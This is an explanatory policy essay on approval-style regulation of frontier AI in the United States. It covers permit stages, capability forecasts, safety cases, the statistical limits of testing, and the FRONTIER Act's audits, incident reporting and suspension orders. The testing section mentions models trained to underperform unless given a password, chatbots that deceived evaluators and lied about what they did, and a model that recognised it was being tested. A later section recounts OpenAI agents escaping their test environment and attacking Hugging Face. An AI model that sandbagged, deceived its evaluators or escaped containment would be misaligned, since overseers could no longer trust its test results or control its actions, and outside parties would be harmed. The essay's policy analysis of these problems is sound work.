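Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a step-by-step design for approval regulation, under which nobody may make or sell a product until an agency has reviewed the evidence that it is safe. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that works much like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests reaching a similar system gradually. Developers would first notify the government of frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each one, and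 eventually wait for approval.

### Who has to prove what

In 1937, the drug company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year, Congress put the burden of proof on the seller by requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

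Aircraft makers and the builders of nuclear plants bear the same burden, but they meet it with different evidence:

| Product | Main evidence | Why officials can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trials on people, in phases that can take ten years altogether | The trials measure a few outcomes in many patients |
| Aircraft | Thousands of hours of test flights, and tests of individual parts | Engineers know how planes fail, and FAA pilots fly some of the tests themselves |
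| Nuclear plants | A safety case, which is a structured argument that the plant is acceptably safe | Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave |

An AI model is most like a drug, because its makers can't predict from its design what it will do and have to test it. But a general-purpose model can go wrong in far more ways than a drug trial could measure. Salvador borrows mainly from aviation because aircraft and AI models go through similar stages of development. The FAA's rules are very specific, however. For example, a two-engine plane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upward after takeoff. Rules like this are based on decades of flights and crashes, and nobody has comparable experience with dangerous AI.

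Nuclear licensing is the closest match to a training permit in timing. American regulators have traditionally granted a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and then a separate license to operate the finished plant. A training permit would likewise be decided before the model exists.

Salvador's strongest evidence for approval regulation is that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Certification failed with the Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing hid what it knew about an unsafe system. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people who are not counted in the American figures. An applicant that has to supply the proof of safety has a motive to leave out bad results.

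### What the developer submits

In Salvador's procedure, the developer talks to the agency informally while still designing the model. It then reports how much computation it plans to use, which determines whether it needs a permit. For most projects above the computation threshold, the agency appoints a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials. The board decides at every later stage whether the project may continue.

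The application for a training permit has five parts:

- the model's design, its training data and how the developer plans to offer it to users
- a schedule showing how much computation each stage of training will use
- a forecast of what the model will be able to do at several points in the run, with margins of error
- the safety measures for the run, which should be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast
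- the security of the data centers and of everyone with access to the model

Belfield would ask for much the same evidence, presented as a safety case for the training run itself. Independent assessors could comment on the safety case before officials decided.

Security is the easiest part of an application to judge. RAND has defined five security levels, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs. If every permit required the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states, nobody would get one. Salvador would instead require stronger security from developers that forecast more capable models.

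This gives developers a reason to forecast accurately, because a developer that guesses too high pays for security it doesn't need, and one that guesses too low may have to stop training partway through. A developer in a hurry might still guess low and take that risk.

The application should also include rules for when to stop training. Salvador mostly leaves that decision to the board, but the chips in the example cost about $150 million for the run, so a developer will argue hard against any pause it didn't agree to beforehand. A rule such as "stop if the model scores ten points above its forecast on the biology tests" would leave less to argue about.

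### What a forecast can show

Forecasts rely on scaling laws. A model's average error in predicting the next word or part of a word tends to fall along a smooth curve as developers use more computation to train it. Developers can train several small models, fit a curve to the models' errors and extend it to estimate the large model's error.

Officials don't care about that error. They want to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, and the connection between the two is loose. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. The developer forecasts that the model will get each step right 95 percent of the time, give or take three percentage points. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack is:

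0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent

A model with a 92 percent chance of success at each step would complete the whole task 19 percent of the time, and one with a 98 percent chance would complete it 67 percent of the time. The developer's forecast is quite precise, but its range includes both a model that usually fails the task and one that usually succeeds.

The same arithmetic can make a capability seem to appear suddenly. A model that gets 80 percent of the steps right will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time, so testers may conclude that the model can't carry it out. *Certified Safe* warns that existing methods for predicting capabilities from the error curve may miss new ones. Someone may also later discover a better way to use the model. When researchers found that having models write out their reasoning improved their answers, all sufficiently capable models got better immediately, with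 no new training.

A forecast can therefore support a claim that a run is routine, such as a somewhat larger version of a model that officials already know. It can't show that the finished model will be safe. This is the main reason for issuing permits in stages, each based on the evidence available by then:

| Decision | What officials have to go on | What the developer may do next |
|---|---|---|
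| Before training | The plan, the forecast, the security and the company's record | Start the run |
| During training | Tests of unfinished versions | Continue the run |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model | Let trusted staff use it |
| Before release | More tests and a full safety case | Offer it to customers |

Refusing many training permits based on forecasts alone would be a mistake. The first decision should depend mostly on security and on whether the developer can stop the run if necessary. Salvador would even accept starting with release permits and adding training permits later, once models are more tempting to steal.

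### Checks during the run

The developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and tests them. If the scores fall outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise the forecast, even if it can't explain what happened. It may also have to improve security. In an extreme case that Salvador describes, a model a third of the way through training is already as good as any in the world and is expected to get much better. The board could then order a pause.

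Salvador assumed that training would take several months. The run in the example takes 31 days, so a board that needed a week to meet would miss almost a quarter of it. Testing also takes time, because a checkpoint is awkward to use and testers should fine-tune a copy before judging what it can do. Either the board has to be available within a day, or the run has to stop automatically when a score is too high.

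While the model trains, the agency draws up a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans how to show that it meets each one. Aviation works the same way. The FAA added 32 special conditions to its usual rules for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger plane.

Writing the list of requirements is perhaps the hardest part of the scheme. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific enough to test, but concedes that a list of specific requirements can look reassuring while leaving out something important. Regulators tend to prepare for disasters like those that have already happened, and hazards that seem manageable separately can become unmanageable in combination. Salvador suggests that early lists rely more on general principles, which would give officials more discretion. This would help them deal with hazards nobody anticipated, but it would also make unfair decisions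 harder to challenge.

### How a safety case works

When the run is finished, the developer carries out the tests and assembles the results into a safety case. It starts with a claim about a particular use of the model and breaks that claim down until there is evidence for each part. Suppose the developer claims that offering the model on a public website would not make a biological attack much more likely. It might argue that:

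- the model gives novices little help with laboratory work, as shown by a trial in which some of them attempt a harmless version with the model and others without it
- filters block dangerous requests, as shown by the failure of hired testers to get around them
- the company quickly cuts off users who keep trying, as shown by drills
- thieves would have trouble taking the weights and running the model without the filters, as shown by a security inspection

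Engineers already use diagrams of safety arguments for submarines, railways and air traffic control. The board must look for weak steps in the developer's argument and for dangers it leaves out. This is difficult because the developer chose the argument and knows the model much better than the board does.

*Certified Safe* mentions a proposal to give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities into one for the whole case. In its example, the developer and the agency might be 99.7 percent sure that a model does not behave in a racist way when making decisions. If a release depended on 100 independent claims, each 99.7 percent certain, the chance that all of them were true would be only 74 percent.

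Extra layers of protection help the developer. If an attacker has to get past three barriers and each fails 10 percent of the time, all three fail only once in a thousand attempts, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because wording that fools the model may also fool the filter, especially if the filter is a similar model.

### What tests can and cannot establish

Testers can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it once, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it can't, because they may not have asked in the right way or given the model the right tools. They therefore have to try whatever a determined user could try after release, including fine-tuning the model if customers will be able to.

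Tests of how often a model misbehaves have a statistical limit. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 random trials without a mistake:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If a model gets through about 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below one in 1,000. With 10 million requests a day, that could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. To be equally confident that there would be fewer than ten a day, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

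All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Volkswagen exploited a similar assumption about cars by installing software in 11 million of them that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. *Certified Safe* describes an AI equivalent, in which a developer trains a model to seem less capable unless the user enters a password. A developer could also submit one model for testing and release another.

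A model might behave differently in tests even if nobody at the company intends it to. Salvador cites experiments in which ordinary chatbots deceived their evaluators and lied about what they had done. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during a test that it was probably being tested. Running a test 3 million times instead of 3,000 doesn't help if the model behaves well only when there are signs of a test.

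Examiners can make this kind of failure less likely. Salvador would give them full access to the model and have them repeat a secret selection of the developer's experiments. They could also run tests that the developer had never seen, disguised as real work. None of this can prove that a model has no hidden tendencies, so the best evidence doesn't depend on the model behaving honestly. An example is proof that the model can't reach the internet or copy its own weights.

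Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that there is no agreed test for loss of control or for AI systems that speed up the development of better AI. These are two of the four risks for which the government could block a release under Amodei's plan. Khan warns that if developers help write the missing tests, they will also help decide what counts as dangerous.

### Decision, conditions and appeal

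The board checks each requirement and then considers the model as a whole. If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it more narrowly, for example to hospitals and laboratories but not to the public. The developer may prefer a narrower release because changing the model means repeating many of the tests.

The standard of proof is harder to settle. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch to 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI model with any confidence. Salvador discusses a looser rule that a developer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep it below a level that is clearly unacceptable.

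When the rule is loose and the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. For example, Anthropic's long trial of whether a model could help novices make biological weapons had no clear result. A result like that counts against release if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, but the developer may go ahead if the agency has to prove that the model is dangerous. Putting the burden on developers will therefore keep some harmless models off the market, and legislators who choose that rule should admit it.

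A successful applicant would get a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. Conditions might include outside monitoring or a procedure for shutting the model down. Salvador doesn't think permits need regular renewal, because new models replace old ones so quickly. But the agency would retest released models from time to time, since new software can make an old model more capable. It could also suspend a permit.

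Internal use needs permission too, though with fewer conditions on issues such as bias, because only trusted employees would use the model. Salvador considers secret internal use one of the hardest violations to prevent, because the company has the weights as soon as the training run ends and its engineers could start using a copy the same day.

A developer that is denied a permit should be able to appeal. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but a lawsuit may last longer than the model stays at the frontier. A second panel inside the agency, with 30 days to decide, would be more useful. It would need written reasons from the board, which it could check against the requirements listed before the tests. An appeal over a training permit would be harder to judge, because the two sides might disagree only about a forecast.

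### Who could say no under the current proposals

Five American proposals would introduce some kind of federal review before models reach the public. They differ on whether anyone can refuse a model, and most don't specify what happens if the review is late.

| Proposal | Permit to train? | Who could block a release? | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Nobody | The developer may release the model |
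| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | No deadline |
| Amodei's plan | No | The government, for four risks | Not specified |
| ControlAI's plan | Yes | An independent regulator | Not specified |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Accounts differ | A new federal department | The initial pause continues until the rules are ready |

According to Khan, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block anything, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI would have much less power than the agency Altman proposed in 2023, which could have revoked a developer's license.

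Publishing CAISI's advice would still have some effect, because a company that released a model against it would look terrible in court if something went wrong. Khan thinks this arrangement could work for most risks, but points out that neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Khan also recognizes the case for not letting a single government office decide what the public may use.

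The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory but would not require approval. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over its code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without doing so. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had done very badly. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, which leaves out internal use.

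Its real purpose is to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. Sen. Blackburn's office has posted a draft of a much larger AI bill that contains sections with the same titles.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and would make outside testing compulsory above a computation threshold. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block releases, subject to safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't explain how those safeguards would work. His list of measures does not include a training permit, but he thinks models may eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and may then need stricter rules.

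The campaign group ControlAI asks for the most explicit permits. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licenses:

1. A training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant would submit a plan for reducing the risks, including how to shut the model down.
2. A compute license for cloud companies and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to identify their customers and track their hardware.
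3. An application license for anyone building a product on a licensed model. The applicant would declare its purpose and the industry it was for.

A bipartisan panel of commissioners would run the agency, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a separate security board could order dangerous models shut down. The balance between parties would make favoritism harder. The compute license, however, covers far too much. Any data center with more than 100 of the chips in the earlier example, each with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, would need one, even though the frontier run uses 100,000.

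The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would start by pausing advanced AI development. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would end only when a new agency had rules and "model review processes" for both development and deployment. That suggests permits for training, but the summary doesn't mention them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, says developers would need federal approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) says the bill would in effect require a permit to work on advanced AI at all, and the head of the agency would decide what counts as advanced.

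On any of these readings, some models would never qualify, because the bill bans superintelligence, which it defines to include any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. An official reviewing a training application would have to predict whether the trained model would be illegal, and the forecasts described above are a poor basis for that prediction.

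In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins writes that the bill is gaining support, though it isn't clear whether moderates will back it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### How many reviews an agency could handle

Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each submitted one model a year and every review took 90 days, the agency would have about one review open at a time.

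Now take a firm that releases four models in seven weeks. The number of its models under review at any time is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the length of a review:

(4 ÷ 49 days) × 90 days ≈ 7.3

Five such firms would have about 37 reviews open at once. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computers and office space, that budget would pay for 200 specialists, or five or six per review if none of them wrote standards or inspected data centers.

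These figures weaken Khan's suggestion that government employees could do the assessments themselves, because the workload depends on the number of models rather than the number of developers. Khan reasons that private assessors are mainly useful when an agency has too many cases, and that five developers is not many, but acknowledges that the workload could grow as developers produce more versions and use more of them internally.

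More money would help, and ControlAI would raise it by charging developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies. Hiring examiners is harder than raising money. Karpf expects outside evaluators to leave to work for the companies they examine, and many government examiners would have come from those companies. Khan therefore recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before examiners can return to the industry.

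If the agency can't keep up, it matters a great deal what happens by default to the applications it hasn't decided. The five firms would submit about 149 models a year. If the agency could review only 100, OpenAI's rule of automatic permission would let about a third through unexamined. Khan would rather give the agency a limited extension, but that only helps with a temporary rush. If every model had to wait for a decision, the backlog would grow by 49 a year, and officials would come under pressure to approve models they had barely looked at.

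The FDA once had a similar problem. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not reject it within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s, kept asking the manufacturer for more data, which restarted the clock each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries but never went on general sale in the United States. A safety system should not depend on an official being so persistent. In 1962, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days.

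A better way to reduce the workload is to review minor versions more quickly. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products that closely resemble licensed ones and are not much more capable. OpenAI's blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. If three of the firm's four models were minor versions that each needed a ten-day check, the firm would have between two and three reviews open instead of seven. The five firms together would have about 12 open reviews, and each could be staffed by 16 people.

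Developers would try to describe every new version as minor. Small improvements can also add up to a large one without any of them requiring a full review. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last model it fully examined, rather than with the previous release.

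## Audits, incident reports, penalties and shutdown orders

Even a careful reviewer will miss some dangers, and a developer may break its commitments once it has a permit. A state therefore also needs ways to check on developers and stop them, and it can use these with or without a permit law.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American plan for doing this without permits. Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members of both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the rules and receive the reports. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties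 of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish a safety framework and follow it; hire an outside auditor every year; send officials a summary of the risks from internal use every three months; register |
| Very large | Hire a government-licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the company's precautions are good enough |

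### Making companies follow their own frameworks

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A company that violated its own framework would be breaking federal law and could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

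Rewriting the framework would be much easier. A developer that made a major change would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Under this bill, Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, because it published its reasons at the time.

Making promises binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company's lawyers will prefer "we will consider additional safeguards" to "we will stop training". The bill partly addresses this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. But the developer would still choose the danger thresholds, so a lot depends on how demanding those requirements are.

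### Auditors and verification organizations

The annual auditor checks whether a large developer followed its framework. If the developer committed to a week of testing for hacking ability before each release, the auditor can look up how long the tests lasted. For very large developers, an independent verification organization would also judge whether a week is enough.

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

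The bill would require a federal license for verification organizations that assess the largest developers, but not for the developers themselves. An applicant would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

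Fathom, a group that supports the bill, expects it to create a competitive market in verification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the approach as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and direct government review. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

The organization must send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to get the findings softened. The company then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the organization has seven more days to say whether that is adequate. By the thirtieth day, the company must send officials the organization's opinion and a summary of the findings.

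The bill punishes a very large developer for skipping an assessment, withholding records or misleading officials, but it sets no fine for rejecting the advice. A company could publish a finding that its precautions were inadequate, say that it disagreed, and keep selling the model. Customers and juries might hold this against the company, but officials could stop the sales only if the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

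Verification organizations would have reasons to be both strict and lenient. An organization would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had recommended the right fix and the developer had ignored it. But a strict organization might lose its clients. If the top tier had five developers, an organization that worked for two of them could lose half its income by losing one.

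The bill also protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The main risk to a lenient organization would therefore be losing its license. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether these organizations were still independent. It would be safer for officials to assign an organization to each developer, so that the developer could not choose a lenient one.

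### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

Verification organizations would judge precautions by whether they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

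Let B be the expected benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. On the most natural reading, a model passes if:

B > p × H

The model in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so its expected harm is $10 billion. If its benefits are worth $50 billion, it easily passes the test even without the $1 billion precaution, whose benefit would be eight times its cost. It would still pass if the chance of catastrophe rose to nearly 5 percent.

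The bill's test is seriously flawed because it compares releasing the model with having no model, when the developer could often release a safer version instead. A rule that developers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable would probably require the safer version. The bill's test also becomes easier to pass as models become more useful, and it lets benefits to customers offset danger to people who never use the model.

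Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would do this weighing themselves despite their strong incentive to release. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, credits the bill with providing a way to halt a release but says Congress should not lightly leave the first decision to the companies. A verification organization would check the companies' judgment only in the top tier, and perhaps months after a release.

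### What a developer must report, and when

The bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorization
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

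The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. A June draft of the bill allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

An incident report has to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation. The report stays confidential. Starting in 2028, Congress would get annual reports with the company names removed.

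### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their test environment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and the public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published its own account five days later, the same week the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill. A statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the attack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

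If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control. The bill doesn't define that term, but it doesn't require that anyone be hurt. The 72-hour deadline would have run from when OpenAI realized what had happened, so its report could have arrived more than two weeks after the agents got out. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because most of the delay came before OpenAI realized. A strict reporting rule can discourage a company from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its models.

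OpenAI would not have had to tell Hugging Face or the public about the attack, so outsiders might still have learned of it only from its victim. But the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment of OpenAI's precautions, and state attorneys general who had signed up for reports would have received OpenAI's report.

California's SB 53, which was already in force, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but most of its incident categories require actual harm, and the attack injured nobody. OpenAI might not have had to report it to California unless the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls. New York's law and the Illinois bill set a 72-hour deadline but define incidents in much the same way. New York's law had not taken effect, and the Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June.

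The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it might not apply to a model that a company has only tested internally. The European Commission's power to fine these developers was not due to begin until August 2.

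A permit would have helped only if its conditions covered internal use. Before OpenAI ran the agents in large numbers, officials could have required it to show that they could not reach outside systems. Congress could also impose that requirement without a permit system. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was seeking to add language on containing AI systems. Such language would address the escape, whereas a reporting deadline applies only after one has happened.

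### Investigators, money and whistleblowers

The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and witnesses after a plane crash, but the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power. Officials could get the documents supporting a verification organization's report and order a special assessment of a very large developer. For a smaller developer, they would depend mostly on what the company chose to tell them, unless the attorney general sued it and obtained documents through the court.

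The Cyber Safety Review Board is a discouraging precedent. It investigated major hacks under an executive order, without subpoena power. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese breach of American telephone companies. A statute would make an AI investigator harder to abolish, but critics of the FRONTIER Act point out that it provides no money. The Under Secretary could charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registration, not to pay the staff who read the incident reports and license the verification organizations.

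The June draft also protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations, but the sponsors left this protection out of the July bill. Employees could still report a critical safety incident confidentially, as could any member of the public, so ARI overstates the problem a little when it complains that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. But an employee who knew that the company had skipped a promised test might not have an incident to report, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing someone who spoke up.

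California and Illinois do protect such employees. They also require developers to tell employees their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These protections would probably survive the federal bill, because it overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports but does not mention retaliation. Congress should still restore the missing section, since employees in other states need protection too.

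### How the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model

Section 8 is the closest the bill comes to a permit requirement. Developers would not need permission to start a training run, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk.

The first step is a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the developer uses all the time allowed, the schedule looks like this:

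| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can ask for an order to be lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

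The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until the Secretary issues a final order, the court can hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. If the Secretary never issues a final order, no court will decide whether the evidence justified the provisional one. The hearing offers limited protection, since the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome.

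A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore stop its newest model for up to 45 days and then drop the matter. That is slightly longer than the minimum six-week delay Anthropic chose for itself, and it could matter a lot in an industry where the leaders are only a few months apart. As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to send the order to Congress within three days and forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. Letting a judge review the order after a week or two would be a much better safeguard, and the suspension could stay in force in the meantime.

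It is unclear whether the Secretary could have suspended OpenAI's agents in July. The agents did little economic damage, but the test is what they might do next. The Secretary would have had to argue that they posed a material risk of a billion-dollar attack, which is hard to prove within days of learning about the incident.

A shutdown order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But even a justified order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had already posted the weights, strangers could keep using their copies.

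Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration, which used export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026, could no longer use them to address such a risk, though it could still use them by citing a less serious danger. By contrast, Hashim says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market.

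### How much the fines would hurt

The fine for most violations is up to $1 million a day. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, and anyone who defied an emergency order could owe $10 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, those sums compare as follows:

| Violation | Daily fine | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to register | $10,000 | 6 seconds |
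| Missing a report or an audit | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |

These fines would be too small to change a decision worth billions of dollars. They might still get companies to do their paperwork, because filing a report is less of a burden than even a small fine and the resulting embarrassment. The bill also allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an emergency order or tells others to. Executives who could treat a $10 million fine as a business expense would probably take the threat of prison seriously.

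### State and European laws

Several jurisdictions already have some of these powers:

| Measure | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Not required | $3 million for a repeat violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
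| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Required for large developers | $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | The Commission can test models itself | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Required for large developers | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not enacted |

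For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also demand documents and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It therefore has much of the power that critics say the FRONTIER Act lacks, and it can impose a fine big enough to matter. These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so nobody yet knows whether officials will use their powers against a major developer.

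The FRONTIER Act would replace large parts of the state laws by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas it covers. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause is aimed at.

Timing makes this worse because the override of state rules has no delay, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Verification would take even longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verification organization after the first suitable one was licensed. Even if that license were issued the day the rules were ready, about 18 months could pass before anyone had to sign a contract. ARI expects the market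 to take years to develop. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state rule in place until its federal replacement took effect.

The June draft would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated model development, but only for three years. The July bill's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had said that the June draft should not pass as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The sponsors partly met both conditions by narrowing the override and adding the emergency orders.

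### The Senate draft and the outlook in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach in September. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). If the government blocked a model's release, the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

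A duty of care would probably fix the flaw in the FRONTIER Act's test. A developer that skipped the precaution in the example would have trouble arguing that it had been careful, no matter how useful its model was. But the duty would be vaguer than a list of required audits and reports, and developers might not know what they had to do until a court told them.

Rozen reported that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons.

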